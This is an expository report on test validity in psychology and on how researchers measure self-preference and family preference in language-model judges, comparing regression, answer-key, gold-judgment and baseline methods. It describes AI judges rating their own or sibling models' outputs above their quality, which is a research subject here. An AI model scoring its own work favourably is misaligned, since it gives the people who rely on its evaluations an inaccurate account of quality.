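In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) offer a simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer qualifies because heating it makes the mercury expand. On this view, correlations may be evidence of validity but do not constitute it.

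Suppose poor sleep makes people anxious and also makes them give gloomy answers to a questionnaire. The scores will correlate with sweating palms and tenseness even if anxiety has no effect on the answers. The questionnaire may fit much of the network, but under this definition it does not measure anxiety. An experimenter could check this by making well-rested people anxious and seeing whether their scores change. Cronbach and Meehl also recommend experiments that change a person's state, so the two accounts can lead to the same test.

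The causal definition has the same weakness as realism about temperature, in that it states what has to be true but not how to find out. Zhao, in *Measuring the non-existent*, objects to assuming at the start that the attribute exists, and argues that a theory of measurement should start from the practice of validation. Stone, in *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology*, separates the validity of a measure from the legitimacy of its construct, so one can doubt that "compulsive rigidity" is a sensible category without doubting the validity of the dot-counting measure. The causal definition seems to better describe what testers want to establish, but they still need something like a network to gather evidence that a test meets it.

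### Two traits and two methods

Scores also depend on how the tester collects them. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voice quality correlated at 0.63, which is implausibly high for the traits themselves. This is a *halo effect*, in which a rater's general impression of a person affects every rating. It is one source of *shared method variance*, the variation that measures share because they use the same method.

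Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, designed a way to detect it: measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Suppose a firm measures diligence and kindness, once by asking employees to rate themselves and once by asking their colleagues. Suppose also that the two traits are unrelated, and that each score is

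score = 0.5T + 0.7M + e.

T is the person's level of the trait, M is the effect of the method and e is random error. In self-ratings, M is how favourably people describe themselves, and in colleagues' ratings it is how well colleagues like them; in each case, M is the same for both traits. If T, M and the scores all have a variance of 1 and the terms are independent, two scores that share only a trait correlate at 0.5² = 0.25, and two that share only a method correlate at 0.7² = 0.49.

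| | Diligence, self | Kindness, self | Diligence, colleagues | Kindness, colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diligence, self | (0.74) | | | |
| Kindness, self | 0.49 | (0.74) | | |
| Diligence, colleagues | 0.25 | 0 | (0.74) | |
| Kindness, colleagues | 0 | 0.25 | 0.49 | (0.74) |

The figures in brackets are *reliabilities*, the correlations between a measure and a repeat of it. Someone with only the self-ratings would see that diligence and kindness correlate at 0.49, and might conclude that a single trait of good character lies behind both. A second researcher with only the colleagues' ratings would confirm the finding. The full table shows that the conclusion is wrong, because diligence measured one way does not correlate with kindness measured the other way.

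Campbell and Fiske ask first that measures of the same trait by different methods correlate to a useful degree. This correlation should also be higher than the correlation between measures that share neither trait nor method, and ideally higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. With three or more traits, the pattern of correlations among them should be the same for every method. The firm's measures fail the same-method comparison because the correlation for the same trait across methods is 0.25, while the correlation between different traits measured by the same method is 0.49.

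Real measures often did worse. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and took a word-association test of the same traits. Their ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while the two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16.

Methods can overlap too. If well-liked employees also describe themselves favourably, so that the two Ms correlate at 0.5, every correlation across methods in the table rises by about 0.25. Someone who had measured only diligence would see the agreement between methods rise from 0.25 to 0.50, although neither measure had improved. Measuring kindness as well would reveal the overlap, because the correlations between diligence and kindness across methods would also rise, from 0 to 0.25. But if employees and colleagues both mistook long hours for diligence, that error would affect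 only one trait, and in the table it would look like agreement about diligence.

Campbell and Fiske discuss tests of mechanical and electrical facts, some in words and some in pictures, that all correlated at between 0.45 and 0.64. By one estimate, a single general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variation. The factor might have been practical experience in workshops, or skill and motivation in taking multiple-choice tests, but nobody could tell which without more varied methods and traits.

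### Contaminated criteria

An employer might check whether a reasoning test predicts good decisions at work by comparing the scores with supervisors' ratings. If supervisors know the scores before they rate, a high score may raise the rating whether or not the employee makes good decisions. *Criterion Theory and Development* (Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, 2024) gives this as an example of *criterion contamination*, in which something extraneous affects the criterion, here the ratings. In *criterion deficiency*, by contrast, the criterion leaves out something relevant, as when a count of sales leaves out customer complaints.

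Suppose the test is worthless and its scores have no connection with performance, but each supervisor's rating equals true performance plus half the test score, with both on scales of the same spread. The correlation between score and rating is then

0.5 / √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 0.45.

A worthless test has gained respectable evidence of validity, and adding more employees only makes the validity estimate more precise. This is a vicious circle in this report's sense, because the test passes validation whether or not it works.

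Contamination can also make a good test look worse. Lefkowitz and Battista (1995), in *Potential Sources of Criterion Bias in Supervisor Ratings Used for Test Validation*, found that supervisors' liking for their subordinates was very strongly associated with the ratings, independent of the employees' ability. If liking is unrelated to test scores, it adds variation to the ratings that the test cannot predict, which lowers the correlation between scores and ratings.

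Campbell and Fiske's own data may have been contaminated. Trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves and their teammates, and assessment staff saw these ratings before making their own. For assertiveness, staff ratings correlated with teammates' ratings at 0.71, while teammates' ratings correlated with self-ratings at only 0.46. The teammates' ratings may have influenced the staff, but the higher correlation could also have arisen because both groups were rating other people rather than themselves, and because both scores combined three people's opinions. Campbell and Fiske presumed that the influence was small because the staff had so much other evidence, but they still gave most weight to the comparison between self-ratings and teammates' ratings.

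*Circular analysis* is a different fault, in which researchers use the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. Suppose a psychologist writes 100 questions that have nothing to do with job performance and tries them on 50 employees. Some of the answers will correlate with performance by chance. If the psychologist combines the ten questions that correlate most strongly into a test, its scores will correlate with performance at about 0.6 among the same 50 employees, but at about zero among 50 new employees.

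Checking a test on new employees reveals whether its ten questions were picked out of a hundred because they happened to fit the original data. It does not reveal contamination if the new employees' supervisors have also seen the scores. Hiding the scores until the supervisors have finished rating prevents contamination, but it does not stop questions from being picked for a chance fit.

### Validation that avoids theory

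Validation can become circular even with fresh data and supervisors who have not seen the scores. Psychologists use a network of theoretical relationships to predict what a test of anxiety should correlate with, but much of what they know about anxiety comes from such tests. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, describe a similar "chicken-and-egg problem" in research on well-being. A measure of well-being looks more credible if it correlates with money, but researchers also want to use the measure to find out whether money goes with well-being.

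Alexandrova and Haybron regard construct validation as a form of coherentism, close to Chang's and Tal's accounts of physical measurement, and think it defensible in principle. They object that in practice researchers rely on statistical tests and avoid theory. The evidence for the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a popular five-item questionnaire, included a correlation of 0.43 with ratings from interviews of 53 elderly people in Illinois. That correlation is adequate by the field's standards, but the worthless reasoning test had one of about the same size, so it is little evidence of validity unless one knows what produced it.

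Nearly everything that might matter to well-being correlates with nearly everything else, so two measures can both look plausible and still disagree. People's evaluations of their lives as a whole correlate fairly closely with income, while their reports of recent feelings are more closely related to whether others treated them with respect and whether they had friends to count on. Some researchers have preferred life evaluations because these are more sensitive to circumstances such as income and good governance. But if well-being consists in pleasant feelings, it may not be very sensitive to those circumstances, and these researchers would be favouring the wrong measure. Choosing between the measures therefore requires some theory of what well-being is, as well as the correlations.

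Avoiding theory can also affect which questions a test contains. PANAS, a mood questionnaire, began as a long list of English mood words. Factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, reduced the list to 20. The final list includes "alert" and "attentive" but leaves out joy, sadness and anxiety. Those omissions are hard to defend in a measure of well-being, however well the remaining words perform statistically.

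Alexandrova and Haybron propose that validation should also cover *normative validity*, or how well a measure respects what is important about its construct. A test of happiness should cover the feelings that matter most to a good life. They admit that philosophers disagree about which feelings those are. They illustrate the risk of a measure missing what matters with popular examples, but do not try to document how common the problem is. Their advice to take up the theoretical questions before testing the instrument, if possible, is useful even without agreement on a theory. If researchers say beforehand that a good measure should correlate more strongly with friendship than with income, the results can show that they were wrong about the measure. It is much harder to show this if they decide afterwards which correlations look plausible.

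## How self-preference is defined and separated from real quality

An employer can keep test scores from supervisors until they have finished rating employees, so the scores don't influence the ratings. Developers can hide each answer's author from a judge model, but a judge that wrote one of the answers still has the knowledge and habits that produced it. Measuring how much this distorts scores requires knowing how good the answers really are, and researchers usually use judges because nobody knows that.

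### Exact definitions

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above what their quality warrants. *Family preference* is the same tendency towards the outputs of sibling models. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, turn both into numbers that a regression can estimate. Slightly simplified, the score that judge j gives to an output of model m is

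score = α + δⱼ + βⱼS + γⱼ[m is j] + λ[m is a sibling of j] + ε.

S is a reference score for the output's quality, which comes from human raters in the main analysis. The constant α is the same for every judge, δⱼ is how lenient judge j is toward all outputs, and βⱼ is how closely its scores follow quality. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. So γⱼ is the number of extra points judge j gives its own output, and λ is the number it gives its siblings' outputs. A judge's own output does not count as a sibling's, which separates the two preferences. ε is random error.

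Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied this to nine models' answers to 596 prompts. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers extra points, two older Claude models gave almost none, and Meta's Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured answers from other models in their own families. Other researchers use one term for a model's preference for its own answers and its preference for its family's. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely models respond to children, reports that judges were modestly more lenient towards responses from their own family, counting the judge itself as a member.

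### When the judge is right

The obvious way to look for self-preference is to compare a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for other models' answers. This goes wrong whenever the answers differ in quality. Take a judge with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, the values in an illustration by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, and set the other terms to zero:

| Quality of own answers | Quality of others' answers | Score for own | Score for others | Gap |
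| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

The bias is 0.25 in every row, but the gap between the scores is more than twice that when the judge writes well and almost zero when it writes badly. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and a weak model may seem impartial even though it scores its own answers far too high. A method for measuring self-preference therefore needs a proxy for true quality.

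### Answer keys and unit tests

An answer key is the cleanest stand-in for real quality. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used 500 mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions about facts, and programming tasks that they could mark by running the code. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, because many judges favour whichever answer comes first.

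Chen, Wei and colleagues call a judge model's choice of its own answer "legitimate" if that answer is right and the other is wrong, and "harmful" if its answer is wrong and the other is right. Only harmful choices rate an answer above its quality. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly legitimate. When exactly one of two mathematics solutions was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

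These figures are compatible because the judge's own solution was seldom the wrong one. Suppose exactly one solution is right in each of 100 comparisons, and the judge's own is right in 96. If the judge chooses itself in 95 of those 96 and in 86% of the other four, it chooses itself about 98.4 times, and 95 of those choices, or 96.5%, are right. An average over all comparisons would hide how poorly the judge does when its own solution is wrong.

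But the 86% does not show that authorship makes a difference. A judge that has wrongly learned that ethanol boils at 87 °C will favour any answer that gives 87 °C, whoever wrote it. Answer keys also exist mainly for tasks that don't need a judge.

### Verdicts from outside models

For open-ended tasks such as giving advice, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replace the key with the combined verdict of three outside models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They call this the *gold judgment*. Let δ be the quality of the judge's own answer minus the quality of its rival's, and let b be the judge's bias towards its own. They assume that the judge chooses itself with probability σ(δ + b), where

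σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would choose the same answer with probability σ(δ). Their measure, the *DBG score*, is the average difference between the two:

DBG = average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ).

A judge's self-preference is measured as the share of comparisons it awards to itself minus the share it wins under the gold judgment. For example, when Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each judged their own answers against the other's, Qwen picked its own in 52.3% of comparisons and Llama picked its own in 50.0%. Under the gold judgment, Qwen won 54.5% and Llama won 45.5%. Qwen therefore scores −2.2 points and Llama scores 4.5, so Llama seems to favour itself. Without the gold judgment, Qwen would have looked like the biased judge, because it picked its own answers more often than Llama picked them.

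The same bias can produce very different DBG scores. If the bias b is 0.5 and the two answers are equally good, the judge's chance of choosing its own rises from 50% to 62%. If its own answer is much better, with δ = 3, the chance rises only from 95% to 97%. Two judges' scores are therefore comparable only when the judges face similar gaps in quality.

To test the gold judgment, Chen, Wang and colleagues had people compare a large and a small Llama model's answers to 100 prompts. People preferred the large model's answer in 63% of cases and the gold judgment preferred it in 66%. People and the gold judgment agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs, but errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The remaining three-point difference is small, but so are many DBG scores, including the 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

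The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7 points, but a judge choosing at random could score about the same without favouring itself. Such a judge picks its own answer in half of all comparisons, so it scores 42 points if the gold judgment prefers its answers in only 8%.

### Pairs of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare only answers that are about equally good, so that the judge has no reason to prefer one for its quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 questions from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.25. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (9.25) and Kimi K2 Thinking (9.375) both recommend cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it.

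The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, and a choice counts as firm only if it is the same both times. The bias is the rate at which the judge firmly chooses its own answer, minus a baseline from pairs written by two other models. One answer in each of those pairs is labeled the "target", and the baseline is the rate at which the judge firmly chooses it. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of its equal pairs and had a baseline of 43.4%, so its bias was 0.307.

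By definition, the baseline counts every pair twice, with each answer as the target once. It therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge reaches a firm verdict, whatever kind of answer the judge prefers. LongCat's baseline means LongCat reached a firm verdict on about 87% of pairs. Subtracting the baseline accounts for judges whose choice changes with the order of the answers. It cannot remove a judge's general preference for a certain length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. A judge that prefers long answers and writes long answers will still appear to favour itself.

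Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three showed no significant bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself, at −0.229. Yang and colleagues also tested whether each model could judge at all, using pairs of answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Llama-3.2-3B had almost exactly zero bias, but it picked the better answer in only 51% of these easy pairs, which is close to random guessing. Seven models scored below the required 80% on this test, including two of the eight that favoured themselves.

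Treating the pairs as equal relies on the two scorers, whose scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the allowed difference. This disagreement matters most when a strong model's answer and a weak model's answer both score 9.25. The strong model's answer is more likely to be the underrated one, so a strong judge that prefers its own answer in such a pair may often be right. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, three experts' quality groupings matched the automatic classification for about 80% of pairs.

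### Same answer, different judges

Researchers can also cancel out quality by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with four model families (Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5). No model judged its own text, so any effect is a preference for the judge's family. A judge from each family compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. Each judgment split one point between the two answers, and the result for a pair is the average over both orders.

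Let P(j,c) be the average support that judge family j gives candidate family c. Awuni and colleagues split it into four parts:

P(j,c) = μ + aⱼ + b_c + γ_jc.

Here μ is the overall average, aⱼ is judge j's generosity, b_c is candidate c's general strength, and γ_jc is the extra support judge j gives candidate c. The four values of b sum to zero, as do the four values of γ for each judge and for each candidate. Every comparison splits exactly one point, so each judge's average support is 0.5, which means μ = 0.5 and aⱼ = 0. The family preference of family f is γ_ff.

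Laid out as a table with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate, P(j,c) offers two ways to estimate it. The natural choice is to look along a row and ask whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports the others:

1. The judge's support for its own family is P(f,f) = 0.5 + b_f + γ_ff.
2. The other three values of b add up to −b_f, and the judge's other three values of γ add up to −γ_ff. Its average support for the other families is therefore 0.5 − (b_f + γ_ff)/3.
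3. The difference is (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff).

This row-wise estimate contains b_f, so a strong family looks biased and a weak one looks fair. Looking down a column instead means asking whether a family gets more support from its own judge than from the others:

1. Support from the family's own judge is again 0.5 + b_f + γ_ff.
2. The other three judges' values of γ for this family add up to −γ_ff, so their average support is 0.5 + b_f − γ_ff/3.
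3. The difference is (4/3)γ_ff, and the family's strength has dropped out.

The results were:

| Family | Support from own judge | Average support from other judges | Row-wise estimate | Column-wise estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | about 0.06 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | about 0.06 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

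A judge's support for the four families adds up to 2, so the Qwen judge gave the other three an average of (2 − 0.620)/3 = 0.460. Subtracting this from 0.620 gives the row-wise estimate of 0.160. The same calculation for Yi gives 0.497 − 0.501 = −0.004. By this estimate, Qwen is the most biased judge and Yi has almost no bias. But Qwen wrote the strongest answers, with b = 0.063, and Yi the weakest, with b = −0.060. After removing the effect of strength, both have a lift of 0.076, and the lift is positive for all four families. The row-wise estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' strength, while the column-wise estimates had a correlation of −0.24.

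The average lift was 6.7 percentage points. Awuni and colleagues note that this is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular ranking, though the two scales measure different things. The effect remained after they controlled for quality, including with human verdicts on some of the pairs, but much of it was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge.

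The column-wise estimate corrects for a family's strength but not for differences in the judges' skill. A judge that answers at random gives every family 0.5. The other judges gave Yi 0.421, so a Yi judge choosing at random would show a lift of 0.079, slightly more than the lift Awuni and colleagues found. Skill can also produce a lift for Qwen, the strongest family, because a discerning Qwen judge should give it more support than less discerning judges do. Gemma is better evidence of family preference because the other judges rated it below average and its own judge rated it above average, which random answering would not produce.

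The judges also changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. When a choice changes, each answer gets half a point, which removes any family preference on that pair from the estimate, so the true lifts could be larger than the measured ones.

### Eight models and 620 clinical questions

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to more recent models and to self-preference. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. *Answer Rank Bias* is the average rank the other seven models give an answer, minus the rank its own author gives it. If the others rank an answer fifth on average and its author ranks it third,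 the bias is 2.

On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed those same answers, out of a possible seven. All eight judges favoured themselves. In the table below, the win rate is the share of competing answers that a judge ranked below its own. The average places follow from the win rates and the biases:

| Judge | Win rate of own answer | Average place from own judge | Average place from other judges | Answer Rank Bias |
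| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Win rates alone would be misleading. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself first, but the other judges also ranked it near the top, at 2.0 on average, so its bias could not have been much above 1 however strongly it favoured itself. The two Qwen models usually ranked themselves near the bottom, but the other judges ranked them slightly lower.

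Raw scores are also misleading because some judges mark more harshly than others. Each judge scored the answers from 0 to 5, and GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges gave them. It still ranked itself above 93.7% of its competitors, so it must have been even harsher with them. The leniency term δⱼ in the regression represents this difference between judges, and ranking removes it.

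In a separate test with 200 simulated consultations, the average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62, with no clear change as the conversations got longer. After two turns, Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations ranked first overall, and it preferred its own in 72.6% of comparisons. After eight turns, its conversations ranked last, and it preferred them in 29.9% of comparisons. Its Answer Rank Bias was positive throughout.

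Judges from the same family placed their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues say that this cannot separate family preference from self-preference, because each judge's ranking of its own answer is part of the average. But their two averages together do allow an estimate. Let x be the average number of places by which a judge raises its own answer, and y the number by which it raises its sibling's, both compared with judges from other families. If the family figure is a plain average over both judges and both answers, then

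(x + y)/2 = 1.27.

One of the seven outside judges is a sibling, so Answer Rank Bias is

x − y/7 = 1.22.

Solving these gives x ≈ 1.39 and y ≈ 1.16. On this estimate, judges favoured their siblings' answers nearly as much as their own.

For 200 of the questions, Ansari and colleagues also told the judges the name of the model that wrote each answer. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, so hiding the names does little to prevent self-preference. However, a model may not know which name is its own.

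Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided that problem by telling judges that an item was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated such choices on a seven-point scale. All ten gave higher ratings when a choice was labelled as their own, whether or not it was. The average difference ranged from 0.29 to 0.57 points, depending on the criterion. Telling a judge plainly that the work is its own can therefore change scores, but judges can also favour their own answers without such a label.

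### A baseline for poor judgment

A judge that chooses at random can appear to prefer its own outputs on several of these measures. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspected that this explained much of the evidence for self-preference. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell a good solution from a bad one, in which case it will sometimes choose its own bad solution by chance.

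Their remedy is to keep the judge and change the author. Suppose the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer. Roytburg and colleagues find another model's answer that is also worse than the reference, and ask the judge to compare that with the reference instead. The self-preference effect is

Δ = P(judge chooses its own bad answer) − P(judge chooses the other model's bad answer).

A judge that chooses at random has a Δ of zero. A judge that wrongly uses 87 °C as the boiling point of ethanol also has a Δ of zero if the other model's answer contains the same mistake.

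They repeated four earlier studies with this baseline, including both by Chen and colleagues. Only 51% of the results remained statistically significant. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, which left 10.4% as a possible effect of authorship.

The baseline also changes which models look biased. The smallest Qwen model, with a DBG score of 41.7 points, chose its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time, but chose other models' inferior answers just as often. Qwen2.5-14B, with a DBG score of only 2.1, chose its own inferior answers 9.2 points more often than those of other models, and the difference was 11.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter version. By DBG score, larger models look less biased, but the larger Qwen models seem to be the ones that actually favour themselves on open-ended instructions.

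Some of the surviving effects are large. On multiple-choice questions about facts, seven of the 11 judges still showed significant self-preference. Llama-3.3-70B chose its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B, which had often preferred its own wrong mathematics solutions, kept an excess of 20 points, but this is based on only 20 problems. All the results for translation and truthfulness stayed significant, with excesses of about 3 to 12 points. On news summaries, however, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose their own inferior work about 18 to 23 points less often than other models' inferior work.

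One weakness of this baseline is that two answers can both be worse than the reference without being equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues got similar but noisier results when they used only answers with the same mistake, or only models of similar ability. If the other answer comes from a model in the judge's family, the subtraction will also remove any preference the judge has for that whole family.

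Chae and colleagues also found that apparent self-preference can come from poor judges. When they hid who had made each selection of story elements, seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average. After they adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average bias was 0.18 points on the seven-point scale. It fell to 0.003 when they dropped two judges that gave nearly everything the same ratings. However, bias varied considerably between individual judges, and opposite biases can cancel out in an average. The models wrote no text in this experiment, so the result does not rule out a preference for their own writing style.

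Poor judgment could explain part of the medical result too. A judge that ranks at random puts its own answer at 4.5 on average. The other judges placed the two Qwen models' answers at 6.6 and 7.0, so a little randomness in the Qwen judges' rankings would be enough to produce their small biases. But randomness can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol put its own answers at 1.7 when the others put them at 4.7, or why Claude Opus 5 put its own at 1.0 when the others put them at 2.0.

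### When the other judges share the error

Most of these methods measure a judge's bias by comparing its verdicts with those of other models. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) goes further by replacing the human scores in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' regression with the average score from the other judges. This makes the measurement much cheaper, but it only finds errors that the other judges don't make. Comparing a judge's score with the others' average for the same answer cancels out the answer's quality, as intended, but also any error that all the judges share, just as the five clocks' shared drift canceled out in every comparison.

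*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives evidence of such shared errors. Model judges' ratings of a model's behaviour agreed with that model's description of itself, but human ratings of the same behaviour did not. The judges' ratings of wordiness also correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Adding more model judges, or checking that they agree with each other, would not have revealed either difference.

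If only some of the other judges share a judge's bias, the measured bias will be too low. Suppose a judge places its own answers two positions too high. If one of the seven outside judges also places those answers two positions too high, the measured bias is 2 − 2/7, or about 1.7. If four of them do, perhaps because they learned from similar data, it is only about 0.9.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the two models that scored the answers. They say they left those models' families out of the test, but one scorer was Gemini, and they tested two Gemma models, which also come from Google. If Gemini overrates Gemma's answers, the "equal" pairs will match them with better answers from other models. A Gemma judge with the same bias would rate the two answers equally and appear impartial. Both Gemma models still showed clear self-preference, which this overlap would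 hide rather than create.

A judge can also look biased when it is right and the other judges are wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol may overrate its own medical answers by three places, or its answers and rankings may both reflect a recent change in treatment that the other seven models missed. The rankings fit either explanation. Blinded review by physicians could help distinguish them, but Ansari and colleagues have not yet completed theirs.

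## Why models favour their own and related text

In an example from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024), a user asked two chatbots for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the objects around the user, then listed ten common blue items. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave its list without an introduction. People preferred GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer, as did GPT-3.5 Turbo when it acted as the judge, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

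At least four explanations fit this case:

- *Recognition*: GPT-4 identified the answer as its own and favoured it for that reason.
- *Familiarity*: GPT-4 favoured the answer because it found the wording easy to predict.
- *Shared style or length*: GPT-4 favours opening caveats, or longer answers, whoever writes them, and it happens to write that way itself.
- *Shared mistakes*: GPT-4 wrongly took the request to be about objects in the room, both when it answered and when it judged.

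More than one of these can be true at once, but they differ on which other text a judge will favour and on what would remove the bias:

| Explanation | What else the judge should favour | What should remove the bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition | Only text it takes for its own | Disguising the author |
| Familiarity | Any text it finds easy to predict | Comparing equally predictable answers |
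| Style or length | Any text with the same features | Matching style and length |
| Shared mistakes | Any answer with the same mistakes | Giving the judge correct information |

### Recognition

The first explanation comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They define *self-recognition* as a model's ability to tell its own outputs from those of other models and people, without assuming that the model has any idea of itself. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles. Each model was shown its own summary beside one by another model or a person and was asked, in separate prompts, which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

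Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. As a model became better at recognising its own summaries, its preference for them increased roughly linearly. Better writing did not explain the stronger preference, because judges slightly preferred the summaries that the models had written before the training.

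Decisiveness could also explain the straight-line relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. Before training, GPT-3.5 changed its preference 58% of the time when the two summaries swapped places, and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time. When results are averaged over both orders, a judge that often switches scores close to 0.5 on both preference and recognition. Training made GPT-3.5 more decisive, which pushes both scores away from 0.5 and could strengthen an existing link between them even if recognition did not cause it. Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, and found that these models fell on the same line. They treat this as evidence that the correlation is not a side effect of training, but the same result would be expected if decisiveness affected both scores. They accept that the correlation does not prove that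 recognition causes self-preference.

Experiments with labels give more direct evidence. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels naming each summary's author, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary now labelled as their own, but this was clear in only one of the two collections of articles. Llama 2 showed no clear effect. In the experiment with story elements, Chae and colleagues found that judges scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own, and lower when it was labelled as another model's, than they had earlier without a label.

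An ordinary judge isn't told which model produced a text, so it would have to work that out. The models' selections of story elements were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to pick the right model out of ten 51% of the time. Yet after adjustment, judges showed almost no preference on average for their own unlabelled selections. A recognisable pattern is therefore not enough to produce the bias, at least when no model has written any of the text.

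### Familiarity and perplexity

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. *Perplexity* measures how poorly the model predicts a whole text. If the model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, each based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a model gives the tokens in a four-token text the probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model predicted the text as well as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because it tends to write tokens it gives high probabilities.

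Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour their own text because it has low perplexity, meaning that they find it predictable. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Most of the six judges for which they could calculate perplexity favoured the more predictable answer, and four did so more strongly than people did. They then compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that did not. For the same difference in perplexity, most judges chose their own answer about as often as they chose another model's, so authorship itself seemed to have no additional effect.

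GPT-4, which had shown the strongest self-preference, was not among these six judges, because its perplexities were unavailable. It agreed with people in 94.5% of cases when they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% when they preferred the other one. Familiarity may explain this gap, but the experiment could not test that explanation.

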